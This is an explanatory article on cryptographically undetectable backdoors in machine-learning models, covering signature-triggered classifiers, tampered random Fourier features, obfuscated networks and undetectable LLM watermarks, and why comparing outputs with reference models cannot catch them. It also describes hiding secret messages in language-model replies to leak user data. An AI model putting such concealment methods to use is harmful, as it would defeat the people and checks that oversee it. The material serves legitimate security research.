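# Undetectable backdoors and the limits of comparing a model's outputs with reference models

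## Backdoors, reference models and what a comparison can see

A backdoor is a behavior that someone plants in a machine learning model and can later activate at will. The trigger is the input, or the feature of an input, that activates it. On all other inputs the model may work as its buyer expects, so ordinary testing easily misses the backdoor.

Backdoors are a concern because many organizations do not train their own models. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* says that some outsource training because they lack the expertise and others because they lack the computing power. They receive a finished model from a trainer they may have no particular reason to trust. One way to check this suspect model is to compare its outputs with those of one or more reference models on the same inputs. The reference models may have been trained by other people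 for the same task or come from separate training runs. The method is appealing because the tester needs no theory of what goes on inside a neural network. How much it catches depends on what the trainer planted and on how much honestly trained models differ from one another.

### The bank and the loan classifier

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company, Snoogle, to train a loan classifier. The input is a customer's name, age, income, address and desired loan amount, and the output is a decision to approve or deny the loan. Before accepting the classifier, the bank measures its accuracy on applications held back from training. This is a good test of accuracy, and Snoogle would have a hard time cheating on it.

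But accuracy is an average over typical applications, so it barely constrains how the classifier treats very unusual ones. Snoogle can build the classifier so that a tiny change to an application turns a denial into an approval. It can then sell a "profile-cleaning" service that tells a customer who wants $20,000 to ask for, say, $20,013.57, a change that would mean nothing to a loan officer.

Goldwasser and colleagues describe a backdoor as a pair of algorithms. The first trains the classifier and produces a secret key. The second uses the key to change any application into a nearly identical one on which the classifier gives the opposite answer. Snoogle can do this for anyone, so the bank has no list of favored customers to discover. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the planted behavior, is 100 percent in this example.

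Would a reference model help the bank? If the bank happened to submit the application for $20,013.57 to both models, then yes: the suspect model would approve it and an honest one would deny it. The difference is really there. The trouble is landing on it.

### Where the idea of an independent check comes from

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes a version of this problem in compilers, the programs that translate the source code people write into the binary code machines run. Thompson describes altering a C compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login command, the resulting program would accept a password of his choosing as well as the correct one. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second alteration, which recognized when the compiler was compiling a compiler and inserted both alterations into the output. He compiled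 this version once, installed the binary, and deleted the alterations from the source. After that, every time someone used the installed compiler to recompile the clean source, the new compiler contained both alterations.

The best-known answer is diverse double-compiling, which Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked out from a short suggestion that Henry Spencer had posted in 1998. (Wheeler first presented the paper in 2005.) Call the suspect compiler A and its claimed source code s. The tester also needs a second compiler, T, which must not share A's tampering. The procedure then has three steps:

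1. Compile s with T. The resulting binary will normally look nothing like A, because T generates different machine code. But if s really is A's source, this new program should behave as A does.
2. Use the new program to compile s again. A program that behaves like A, given s, should produce whatever A produces when given s. For an honest compiler that can reproduce itself, this is A.
3. Compare the final binary with A, bit for bit.

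If the two match, A contains nothing that its source does not. The suspect compiler never runs during these steps, so it has no chance to interfere with them. (A separate control, in which A compiles its own source, checks beforehand that A can reproduce itself.)

Two compilers usually give different outputs, as Wheeler stresses in *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, but the second compilation makes exact equality attainable. Wheeler's 2009 dissertation added a formal proof and demonstrations on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small Lisp compiler that had been deliberately corrupted. A pass establishes only that the source and binary correspond, so a reader of the source knows what the binary does. The source may still contain openly malicious code.

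Wheeler also considered an easier check, in which a tester compiles many random programs with both the suspect compiler and a reference compiler, then sees whether the results behave differently. He wrote that this was "extremely unlikely" to find Trojan horses of Thompson's kind. This is the check that most resembles what a tester can do with a machine learning model.

### Why two honest models do not match

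Diverse double-compiling works only if the compiler is deterministic, meaning that the same input always yields the same output. Compiler writers can ensure this fairly easily, and Wheeler treats uncontrolled randomness in a compiler as a defect to fix.

Training a neural network, by contrast, uses randomness on purpose. The weights (the numbers that training adjusts) start at random values, and the training examples arrive in random order. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) ran each of 186 experiments on image classification and time-series forecasting 100 times, changing only the seed of the random number generator. They found that a model's performance is a distribution of values, often lopsided. They also cite Summers and Dinneen, who found that changing a single weight by the smallest amount a machine can represent led to substantial differences in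 performance.

Fixing the seed does not prevent this. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ in its last digits from a + (b + c), and different processors add long sums in different orders. The discrepancies grow over millions of steps. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, held the software version and the seed fixed across three types of graphics processor and still got diverging results. Such models can have similar accuracy but make very different predictions on particular inputs. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) gives the usual name for these conflicts, "predictive multiplicity". Clean disagreement is the rate at which two honestly trained models give different outputs on the same inputs, and a tester has to expect some of it.

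An important exception is training that can be replayed exactly. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) at the company Gensyn trained a language model of 1.6 billion parameters so that anyone can replay any single training step on ordinary hardware and get the same result to the last bit. They fixed the order of every sum and every batch of data, at roughly five times the cost of well-optimized training. Srivastava and colleagues achieved exact replication on smaller models by having the trainer record which way certain numbers rounded. Either method allows an equality test like Wheeler's, which, where a buyer can get one, is far stronger evidence than a comparison of outputs. But the trainer must cooperate from the start and hand over the data, the code and the seeds, so the bank that receives only a finished classifier has nothing to replay. Wheeler's caveat also still applies,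 since even a perfect replay confirms only that the model came from the declared recipe, not that the recipe was benign.

Without equality, the tester has to ask a statistical question, whether the suspect model differs from honest models by more than they differ from each other. The tester cannot answer this with a single reference model, and so uses a set of them, called a reference pool, to estimate how much honest models normally differ. If the models in a pool disagree with one another on 3 to 5 percent of loan applications, a suspect model that disagrees with them on 4 percent is not unusual, but a disagreement rate of 12 percent needs explaining.

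Tampering is easier to hide when a comparison no longer requires equal outputs. Wheeler warned that when compiled files do not quite match, showing the remaining differences to be harmless, "in the presence of an adversary, is extremely difficult". A malicious trainer who knows that the bank will tolerate 4 percent disagreement can try to keep a backdoor's effects within that limit.

### What the tester sees, and when

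A tester with black-box access can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. With white-box access, they can also read the full description of the model, including its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that these terms describe what the person looking for the backdoor can do. The person planting it controls the training in both cases.

Black-box access varies in how much it reveals. The least informative output is a label alone, such as "approve". Probabilities are more informative. If reference models give an application a 93 percent chance of repayment and the suspect model gives it 71 percent, the models may all return the same label even though their probabilities clearly differ.

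Text from a language model is harder to compare. The model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and the system usually draws one at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently. A tester who sees only the text therefore has to collect many answers and compare their distributions. Seeing the probabilities helps a good deal, but they also vary slightly between runs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports 50 repeated runs on each of several models. The probabilities of about 90 percent of tokens varied by less than 0.01 percent, but for roughly 1 percent of tokens the variation reached 5 percent. So a tester cannot treat every tiny discrepancy as a sign of tampering.

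Weights are the hardest evidence to compare directly, although they look like the richest. Two training runs can end with different weights even when nobody has planted a backdoor in either model. White-box access is useful mainly to a tester who knows what sort of structure to look for.

In an offline comparison, the tester compares the models before use, on inputs the tester chooses. The bank might run 10,000 old applications through the suspect classifier and the reference pool before signing the contract, but it would have to find the trigger itself. In a live comparison, the bank keeps a reference model running and sends it each application that arrives. The customer who paid Snoogle has to submit the altered application to get the loan, so the bank receives the trigger without having to search for it. The bank must still tell the disagreement caused by the trigger apart from the ordinary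 ones.

### "Negligible" and "computationally indistinguishable"

Goldwasser and colleagues use two terms from cryptography to define precisely what makes a backdoor undetectable. A tester receives a model that is either cleanly trained or backdoored and must say which. The tester's advantage is the difference between the probability of answering "backdoored" when the model has a backdoor and the probability of giving the same answer when it has none. Someone who guesses blindly has an advantage of zero.

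Two things are computationally indistinguishable if no algorithm running in polynomial time can tell them apart with more than a negligible advantage. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, where n measures the size of the problem (here, n can be thought of as the length of the secret key in bits). An advantage is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually drops below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n¹⁰⁰ and one over any other polynomial in n.

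A small trigger probability is not enough to hide a backdoor from random queries. Suppose the key has n = 128 bits and each query has a 1/n² chance, or 1 in 16,384, of hitting a trigger. A tester who makes 16,384 random queries then has about a 63 percent chance of hitting at least one. If the probability is instead 1/2ⁿ, about 3 in 10³⁹, a tester who makes a billion queries a second for a year has a chance of roughly 1 in 10²². Doubling the key to 256 bits makes the first kind of trigger four times rarer and the second about 3 × 10³⁸ times rarer, and the trainer can lengthen a key far more easily than the bank can add queries.

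A backdoor is black-box undetectable if the backdoored model is computationally indistinguishable from a cleanly trained one to any tester with black-box access. This applies only to testers with limited computing time, since a tester with unlimited time could find the altered inputs by brute force. The definition compares the whole range of models that honest training might produce with the whole range that the malicious procedure might. A reference pool is only a sample from the honest range, so if the definition holds, no feasible number of reference models will help a black-box tester.

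### Four kinds of planted behavior

How rare a trigger is, and who could find it, varies a great deal from one planted behavior to another.

Some planted behavior is always active. Snoogle might tilt the classifier so that every applicant looks slightly riskier than they are. This isn't strictly a backdoor, because it needs no trigger. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of a trainer who adds data that spread misinformation. Such behavior shows up on ordinary inputs, so the tester only has to distinguish it from the normal disagreement between clean models.

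The trigger can also be a feature that occurs naturally in ordinary inputs. For example, the classifier might treat applicants from one district differently. If one application in 200 comes from there, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about five, so the tester will probably have some triggered inputs without knowing which they are. The backdoor that Srivastava and colleagues imagine, which advances a political agenda on specific prompts, could work the same way if those prompts concern a topic people often ask about.

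Snoogle might choose a rare phrase as the trigger, such as a string of characters in the address line that no genuine customer would write. Random sampling would then almost certainly miss it. But training the model to respond to the phrase adjusts weights that also handle ordinary applications, so it may change the model's outputs on inputs that do not contain the trigger. A tester could find such an off-trigger difference without guessing the phrase.

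The hardest case for the tester is a trigger that depends on a cryptographic key. There is no fixed phrase to find, because the low-order digits that activate the backdoor depend on both the key and the rest of the customer's application, so one customer's digits don't work for the next. Goldwasser and colleagues build such a trigger from digital signatures and add it to an already trained classifier. On an ordinary application, the backdoored classifier returns the original classifier's answer, so the two don't differ when the trigger is absent either.

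## Proofs that output comparison must miss some backdoors

Goldwasser and colleagues develop their key-dependent trigger from a simpler one that uses no cryptography. The simpler trigger is a checksum, a small calculation on the input that almost never succeeds by accident, but anyone who knows a secret can make it succeed.

### The checksum version

Suppose the classifier's input is a long list of positive and negative numbers. The trainer divides the list into n groups and picks a secret random bit for each. A small circuit counts the non-negative numbers in each group and outputs 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even. The checksum passes only if every group's result matches its secret bit.

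Suppose three groups have the secret bits 1, 0 and 1, and an input's groups contain 3, 5 and 2 non-negative numbers. The counts are odd, odd and even, so only the first group matches. Flipping the sign of any one number in each of the other two groups makes the checksum pass. With n groups, the trainer never has to flip more than n signs, and the size of each number stays the same. Someone who doesn't know the secret bits passes with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is 1 in 8 in this example. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a value like n = 2,048, which makes the probability less than 1 in 10⁶¹⁶.

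The trainer puts this circuit beside the original classifier and adds a switch. When the checksum fails, the switch outputs the original classifier's answer. When the checksum passes, the switch outputs the sign of one other number in the input, which the trainer has reserved for this. The trainer can therefore also choose the answer by flipping at most one more sign.

This already defeats a tester with black-box access. Until a query passes the checksum, every output is the same as the original classifier's, so the tester learns nothing about the secret bits from the outputs and each new query is another blind guess.

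The secret is easy to steal. Anyone who reads the network can see the bits and use the backdoor. Anyone who collects enough triggered inputs can also work out the secret, since each input satisfies the same fixed conditions. For example, Snoogle's customers could compare their altered applications and start their own profile-cleaning service.

### Digital signatures

A digital signature lets everyone check who wrote a message without letting them write messages in that person's name. A signature scheme consists of three algorithms:

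- Key generation produces a private signing key and a matching public verification key.
- Signing takes the signing key and a message and produces a signature, which is a string of bits.
- Verification takes the verification key, a message and a claimed signature, and either accepts or rejects.

A phone that installs only genuine updates works this way. It holds the manufacturer's public verification key, and someone who takes the phone apart still cannot sign a fake update.

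Cryptographers define the security of a signature scheme through a game. A forger receives the verification key and may request signatures on as many messages as they like. The forger wins by producing a valid message-signature pair that they were not given. The scheme is unforgeable if every polynomial-time forger wins with negligible probability. Goldwasser and colleagues use a strong form of this requirement, which counts even a new signature on an already signed message as a forgery.

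Unforgeable signature schemes exist if one-way functions do. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is the usual candidate, because nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. No one has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also settle the P versus NP problem. But assuming they exist is about the weakest assumption a cryptographer can make, and Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) call it the minimal one in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. If the assumption is false, every digital signature scheme can be broken.

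### The signature version

Goldwasser and colleagues replace the checksum with signature verification. They treat the input as a string of bits in three parts. The first part, w, is most of the application. Then comes a single bit, y, and then n bits called σ, which the backdoored classifier treats as a possible signature. It works as follows:

1. Run the verification algorithm on the message (w, y) and the candidate signature σ.
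2. If verification rejects, return the original classifier's output on the whole input.
3. If verification accepts, return the answer that y encodes.

With h for the original classifier, h̃ for the backdoored one, vk for the verification key, and +1 and −1 for "approve" and "deny", this is

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if Verify(vk, (w, y), σ) accepts, and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

An honest customer's application also has bits in the σ position, but they are ordinary form contents, so they fail verification and the customer gets the original classifier's decision. To trigger the backdoor, Snoogle leaves w unchanged, sets y to the decision it wants, signs (w, y) with its private key and writes the signature over σ. This changes at most n + 1 bits of the application.

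A neural network can verify signatures because it can imitate any circuit made of simple logical operations, with one layer for each layer of the circuit. To keep the number of layers small, Goldwasser and colleagues have the trainer extend the signature to include a full record of the verification calculation. The record makes σ longer, but the network then only has to check that each small step is correct, which it can do for all the steps at once. They also describe signature schemes, based on hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions, whose verification fits in four layers. Adding such a verifier to a network with four or more layers doesn't make the network deeper.

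### Why detecting the backdoor would mean forging a signature

If one-way functions exist, then for every training procedure there is a backdoor that is black-box undetectable, meaning that no polynomial-time tester who can only query the model has more than a negligible advantage in distinguishing it from an honestly trained one. The backdoor in this theorem is also non-replicable.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove this in a few lines by reduction, which means showing that anyone who could detect the backdoor could also forge signatures. Suppose that some tester has an advantage of ε, and that a forger has the verification key but not the signing key. The forger can then use the tester like this:

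1. Train a clean classifier h with the honest procedure.
2. Invite the tester to start querying, and pretend to be the suspect model.
3. For each query (w, y, σ), run the verification algorithm. If it rejects, reply with h's output.
4. If it ever accepts, stop and submit (w, y) and σ as a forgery.

The replies in step 3 exactly match the backdoored classifier's, because that classifier returns h's output whenever verification rejects. The forger can therefore produce them without the signing key. A tester querying the clean classifier would get the same replies. The two classifiers' replies differ only when a query contains a valid signature.

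Let E be the event that at least one of the tester's queries contains a valid signature. In runs without E, the tester sees the same replies in both cases, so it reaches each verdict equally often. The entire advantage ε therefore comes from runs with E, and the probability of E is at least ε. The forger succeeds whenever E happens, so a tester with an advantage of 1 percent would give a forger who succeeds at least 1 percent of the time. This forger needs only the tester's running time plus one training run and one verification per query. An unforgeable signature scheme rules out such a forger for large n, and therefore such a tester.

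The argument holds however the tester chooses queries, whether from old applications, from random strings, or by a search in which each query depends on the previous replies. Goldwasser and colleagues complain that earlier researchers called backdoors undetectable because they evaded the detectors that existed at the time, which invites a contest between new backdoors and new detectors. The reduction also applies to detectors that nobody has invented yet, as long as they run in polynomial time and work by making queries.

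### Why reference models do not help

The best reference model the bank could have is h, the classifier Snoogle had before adding the verification routine. The bank could then compare the outputs of h and the backdoored version on any inputs it likes. The two agree on clean inputs, so a single difference would expose Snoogle.

A tester who has a copy of the original classifier h still won't find an input on which h and the backdoored classifier differ. The forger trained h in step 1 and can give the tester a copy, so the rest of the proof is unchanged. Any such input must contain a valid signature, so finding one is as hard as forging a signature. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that even the full description of the backdoored model doesn't help anyone find such an input, because it contains the verification key but not the signing key.

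If the exact clean twin doesn't help, independently trained models are unlikely to help either. The theorem already covers them, because an efficient tester could have trained them itself. The argument still holds if the bank borrows models from other lenders who have private data, because the forger can borrow them too. It requires only that the people who trained the reference models did not have Snoogle's signing key.

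Suppose the bank has 20 reference models and 10,000 old applications, and h disagrees with the majority of the pool on 412 of the applications. Unless one of the applications contains a valid signature, the backdoored classifier disagrees with the majority on the same 412. Its accuracy in each district also matches h's, as do any probabilities it reports. If the bank trained 2,000 reference models, it could measure very precisely how much honest classifiers differ, but it would still find nothing unusual in the backdoored classifier's outputs.

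All of this applies to offline comparison. In a live comparison, Snoogle's customers supply the valid signatures themselves.

### What the theorem requires

The input must have enough room for a signature. Goldwasser and colleagues remark that in practice it has to be longer than the security parameter n, and their own loan example doesn't obviously satisfy this. In that example, Snoogle's customer asks for $20,013.57 instead of $20,000. There are only 10,000 amounts from $20,000.00 to $20,099.99, about 13 bits of choice, so the bank could try them all. A signature in the widely used Ed25519 scheme takes 512 bits, which won't fit in a form with five short fields unless the name and address can include a lot of arbitrary text.

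A signature is much easier to hide in an image. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and writing a 512-bit signature into their lowest-order bits would affect about a third of 1 percent of them, each by too little for anyone to see. An application with a scanned document attached would therefore have ample room for one. The signature must survive until it reaches the classifier, however, and a bank that first rounds or compresses its inputs could destroy it. Goldwasser and colleagues reply that error-correcting codes, which add redundancy so that a message survives some damage, would make the trigger less fragile.

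The theorem also lets the trainer change the network in any way. Snoogle builds the verification routine and attaches it to the network. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) examines a trainer who can only add mislabeled examples to the training data. This attacker has a secret rule for which inputs are triggers, labels some training examples by that rule, and relies on ordinary training to produce the backdoor.

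Kaneko's argument is simple and, I think, hard to refute. If training on m labeled examples produces a model that responds to the right inputs, then training has learned the rule from those examples.

A defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker can run the same training and learn the rule equally well. The attacker therefore cannot use training to install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. The attacker can avoid this limit by editing the weights directly or by tampering with the randomness of training. Kaneko classifies the signature backdoor as direct modification of the model.

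Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the attacker tried to install one of two secret rules. Under the easy rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, a sequence was a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. With 10,000 triggered examples, the models learned to tell triggers from non-triggers under the easy rule with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and defenders recovered the rule with 85 to 93 percent accuracy. Under the hard rule, both the models and the defenders scored about 50 percent, no better than chance. The attacker's models had memorized many of their training examples, scoring 82 to 87 percent on those, but had learned nothing that worked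 on new ones.

This should reassure the bank only somewhat. Kaneko's defender starts with a supply of labeled triggers, which a bank checking a new classifier normally lacks. Kaneko also says that the result concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. A rare phrase planted through poisoned data may still be very hard to find, even without a cryptographic proof that it is undetectable.

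The theorem also does not guarantee that a backdoor is undetectable if its triggers occur naturally. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the inputs that trigger an undetectable backdoor must have vanishing density in the data, so ordinary applications almost never contain a trigger. The classifier that treats one district differently is far from meeting this condition, because ordinary applications come from that district.

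The signature construction is not designed to hide the backdoor from someone who reads the weights. A loan classifier would have little legitimate reason to contain a signature-verification routine. Other constructions, including the one by Bogdanov and colleagues, do hide the backdoor from such readers in certain kinds of network, and researchers have begun to test related designs on working image classifiers.

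### Why captured triggers do not reveal how to make more

Suppose the bank catches fifty of Snoogle's customers and keeps their applications. A large enough collection reveals the secret in the checksum version, but in the signature version each application is just a message with its signature. Unforgeability is defined to hold even if the forger has collected as many signed messages as they want, so the fifty applications do not help the bank produce a new one.

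Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability and define it by comparing two attackers. Both have the backdoored model, but only one can request a triggered version of any input. Each tries to produce two nearly identical inputs that the model classifies differently. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every attacker who can request triggered inputs, some attacker who cannot has at most a negligibly lower chance of success.

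The definition has to be a comparison because ordinary classifiers also have adversarial examples, small changes to an input that flip the output even though nobody planted a backdoor. An attacker might find one of these without using the backdoor. The definition also bars attackers from reusing triggered inputs they have received. Otherwise, an attacker could change such an input slightly so that its signature no longer verified, then present the original and changed inputs as a new discovery.

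In the proof, an attacker who cannot request triggered inputs can generate a fresh pair of keys and put the new verification key into their copy of the model. With the matching signing key, they can make as many triggered inputs as they want and feed them to the algorithm of an attacker who can request such inputs. If this algorithm produces a new triggered input, that input cannot contain a valid signature, because that would be a forgery. The difference in output must therefore come from the underlying classifier, so it also occurs in the original model.

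Non-replicability protects Snoogle's business more than it hides the backdoor. The bank can expose the backdoor in a side-by-side comparison using only one of the fifty applications. If it can also read the weights, it can extract the verification key and check every new application for a valid signature, but it can't create a valid signature itself.

Bogdanov and colleagues point out that Goldwasser and colleagues do not analyze whether someone without the key could find equally strong adversarial examples by other means. If the classifier is easy to fool anyway, Snoogle's key adds little. The key is most useful when the honest training procedure yields classifiers that are robust to small changes, because then the backdoor may be the only way to fool the model.

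### A planted pattern that needs no trigger

The signature backdoor escapes comparison because nobody can find the inputs on which it acts. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) shows that a planted behavior can also go undetected when it affects nearly every long output. The planted behavior is a watermark with a benign purpose, which is to let a model's owner recognize text that the model generated. Only someone who holds the key can detect it.

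The watermarking scheme treats text as a string of bits. This is no real restriction, since 17 bits are enough to number every token GPT-4 uses. For each new bit, the model supplies a probability p that the bit is 1. Ordinary sampling draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if u is at most p. The watermarked version follows the same rule but takes u from a secret key. If p is 0.7, a secret value of 0.42 gives a 1 and 0.85 gives a 0. To someone who doesn't know the secret values, the chance of a 1 is 70 percent with or without the watermark. If the secret values are truly random and the provider uses each only once, the watermark doesn't change the distribution of texts at all.

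The key holder can check whether text fits the secret values u by scoring each bit ln(1/u) if it is 1 and ln(1/(1 − u)) if it is 0. Text unrelated to the key scores an average of 1 per bit. Watermarked text averages 1 + ln 2 × H(p), where H(p) is the entropy of the choice in bits. H(p) is 1 when both values are equally likely and 0 when the outcome is certain. For 1,000 evenly balanced bits, the expected total is about 1,693 with the watermark and 1,000 without it, where the standard deviation is about 32.

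Using the same secret values for every text would make the scheme detectable, because the same prompt would always produce the same reply. Christ and colleagues therefore sample the opening of each text normally, until it contains enough real randomness to be almost certainly unique. They then feed this opening and the key into a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose outputs no efficient algorithm can tell from random numbers, and use the results as the secret values for the rest of the text. The key holder doesn't know where the opening ended, but can try every possible endpoint.

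Randomness here means empirical entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability that the model would produce a given text. A text with a 1 in 1,024 chance has 10 bits. If each opening has at least 128 bits, the chance that at least two of a billion texts share an opening is less than 1 in 10²⁰.

Comparing output distributions cannot reveal the pattern, because the pattern relates the text to the key, and the tester has only the text. Christ and colleagues' definition even lets the tester query both the original model and the suspect one, with any prompts in any order, so here too the tester can compare against the exact clean model. If the secret values were truly random, both models would produce the same distribution of texts, as long as no two openings coincided. A tester who found a difference would therefore be distinguishing the pseudorandom function from a random one. One-way functions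 are enough to build pseudorandom functions that prevent this, so the assumption is the same as for the signature backdoor.

The concealment does not depend on the text's entropy, but the guarantee that the key holder will recognize the text does. Christ and colleagues prove that the key holder will recognize a text of L bits if its empirical entropy is at least about 5.8 × λ × √L, where λ is the security parameter. With λ = 128, a text of a million bits (some 59,000 tokens) would need about 739,000 bits of entropy. The requirement is this high because the proof makes false alarms almost impossible. A key holder who tolerates a few false alarms could recognize texts with much less entropy.

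An undetectable watermark must leave texts with very little entropy unmarked. Suppose the model answers a factual question with the same word 99.9 percent of the time. Any watermark in that answer would change how often the word appears, and a tester could detect the change by asking repeatedly and counting. Christ and colleagues show more generally that if a scheme marks texts with at most t bits of empirical entropy, a tester can detect it with a number of queries that grows exponentially in t. There are at most 2ᵗ such texts, so for small t the tester can estimate the frequency of each one. Their scheme avoids this kind of detection by sampling normally until enough entropy has accumulated.

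A tester with unlimited computing time could also detect the watermark by trying every possible key. The watermark is also easy to destroy. Christ and colleagues mention asking the model to put an emoji between every pair of words and then deleting the emojis. Mazor, Morgan and Pass note that the original scheme works only if a large block of text stays completely unchanged, and they construct one that survives random replacement of nearly half the tokens, under a stronger cryptographic assumption, in *Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* A buyer who has the weights can avoid the watermark by drawing the random numbers independently, since the watermark is in the sampling and does not change the model's probabilities.

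A watermark shows only that a text came from a particular model. *Excuse me, sir?* (Zamir, 2024) extends the method so that a model's responses can carry any secret message, which only someone with the key can extract. A dishonest provider could use this to leak a user's confidential details in replies that look normal, and comparing those replies with the original model's would not reveal the leak.

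## Backdoors hidden from readers of the weights

A buyer who reads the weights could notice the signature-verification routine, but a trainer might be able to plant a backdoor that such a buyer could not detect. A backdoor is white-box undetectable if the backdoored model is computationally indistinguishable from a cleanly trained one, even to a tester who has the weights. White-box undetectability implies black-box undetectability, since anyone who has the weights can compute the model's output on any input.

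Goldwasser and colleagues construct such backdoors for two simple kinds of network. In both, the trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

### Flipping every Fourier feature

Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced random Fourier features in 2007. A network of this kind has one hidden layer, and training it takes three steps:

1. For each feature, draw a list g of random numbers, one for each entry of the input, from the standard Gaussian distribution (the bell curve). Also draw a random number b between 0 and 1.
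2. Compute the feature's value on an input x as cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)). Here ⟨g, x⟩ is the inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of g and x and adds up the results.
3. Fit one weight per feature, using any method for training a linear classifier. The network's answer is the sign of the weighted sum of the features.

Only the last step changes any weights in response to the data. The random numbers from the first step stay as they are.

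To plant the backdoor, the trainer picks a secret vector s and draws every g so that ⟨g, s⟩ is very close to a half-integer, such as 7.5 or −2.5. Each unit of inner product turns the cosine's angle through a full circle. Adding s to an input therefore turns each angle by some number of full circles plus about half a circle, and the half circle reverses the cosine's sign. Suppose ⟨g, x⟩ is 3.2, b is 0.1 and ⟨g, s⟩ is 7.5. The feature is cos(2π × 3.3), about −0.31, before s is added and cos(2π × 10.8), about +0.31, afterwards. Every feature flips, so the weighted sum flips too, and a denial becomes an approval. Only inputs almost exactly on the boundary between the two answers might not flip, and Goldwasser and colleagues exclude these by assumption.

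The secret vector s can leave most of the input unchanged. For example, if the input has 10,000 entries, s can have 100 nonzero entries and a length of 20.

### Why nobody can see the slices

With honestly drawn random numbers, ⟨g, s⟩ follows a bell curve. For a secret vector of length 20, most values fall between −40 and 40. With the trainer's numbers, the curve has the same overall shape but consists of thin slices centered on the half-integers. Cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Anyone who knows s can see the slices by computing the inner products, but anyone else has to find the direction of s in a space of many dimensions.

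The belief that no efficient algorithm can do this rests on the presumed difficulty of a problem called continuous learning with errors. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang showed that solving it would also solve a hard problem about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography being developed to withstand quantum computers depends on the same kind of problem.

The proof is another reduction. Running the rest of the training on Gaussian vectors produces a clean network, and running it on pancake vectors produces a backdoored one. A tester who could tell the two networks apart could therefore tell the two kinds of vector apart, which contradicts the assumption.

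This tester may have the training data and all the random numbers as well as the weights. As with the signature backdoor, a pool of reference models doesn't help the tester detect the backdoor, even if the tester compares weights as well as outputs. Existing detectors that look for directions of unusual variation also fail unless they solve the lattice problem.

However, the backdoor is easy to copy. A customer who knows both their original application and the altered one can subtract one from the other to get s, then use s on anyone's application. The signature backdoor does not have this weakness.

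The second kind of network uses rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero. Each feature is the larger of 0 and the inner product ⟨g, x⟩, and the network compares the average feature with a threshold. The trainer draws the vectors g from a distribution that varies slightly more in one secret direction. Adding a multiple of this direction to an input spreads the inner products more widely. The ReLUs set the negative ones to zero, so the average rises and can cross the threshold. The backdoor can only raise the average, which is enough to turn a loan denial into an approval.

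Finding the secret direction is a version of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA). This problem is hard if the planted clique conjecture is true, meaning that no efficient algorithm can reliably detect a small group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random network. Goldwasser and colleagues only sketch the proof and present the construction mainly as evidence that their approach extends beyond Fourier features.

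### Certifying the random numbers

Suppose the bank demands a mathematical proof that Snoogle ran the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data. Snoogle can supply a valid proof and still deliver a backdoored network, because the algorithm takes random numbers as an input and the proof doesn't establish where they came from. Publishing the numbers doesn't help, since they look random to everyone except Snoogle.

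Exact replay has the same gap, because if Snoogle supplies its initial random weights as a file, the bank can repeat the training and get a bit-for-bit identical network, backdoor included. A short seed is safer if a standard public generator expands it into the random numbers. Snoogle then cannot choose the numbers individually and would have to search for a seed that happened to produce the slices.

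Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to stop Snoogle from manipulating the random numbers. The bank can supply them itself, Snoogle can prove that it sampled them correctly, or several servers can generate them together using a coin-flipping protocol. In a simple protocol of this kind, each server commits to a random string before seeing the others, and the final string combines them all. The result is random as long as at least one server is honest.

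Proving that the training was done correctly takes the trainer considerably more work than the training itself. A more serious problem is that this remedy only helps a buyer who knows which algorithm to run but lacks the computers. A bank that hires Snoogle for its expertise has no agreed procedure to check the training against.

### Hiding a backdoor in an obfuscated network

Most companies use networks that are very different from Fourier features and one-layer ReLU networks. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) covers networks trained by any method, but only if the trainer obfuscates them before release.

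Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but its code is very hard to understand. The form used here, indistinguishability obfuscation, guarantees that if two programs of equal size give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

The obvious plan is to obfuscate a network that contains the signature backdoor. This isn't enough, because that network and the clean one give different outputs on signed inputs, so the guarantee does not apply to them. Kalavasis and colleagues get around the difficulty with a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a random seed of λ bits into 2λ bits that no efficient algorithm can tell from truly random ones. The argument compares three programs:

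1. The first is the clean network, obfuscated.
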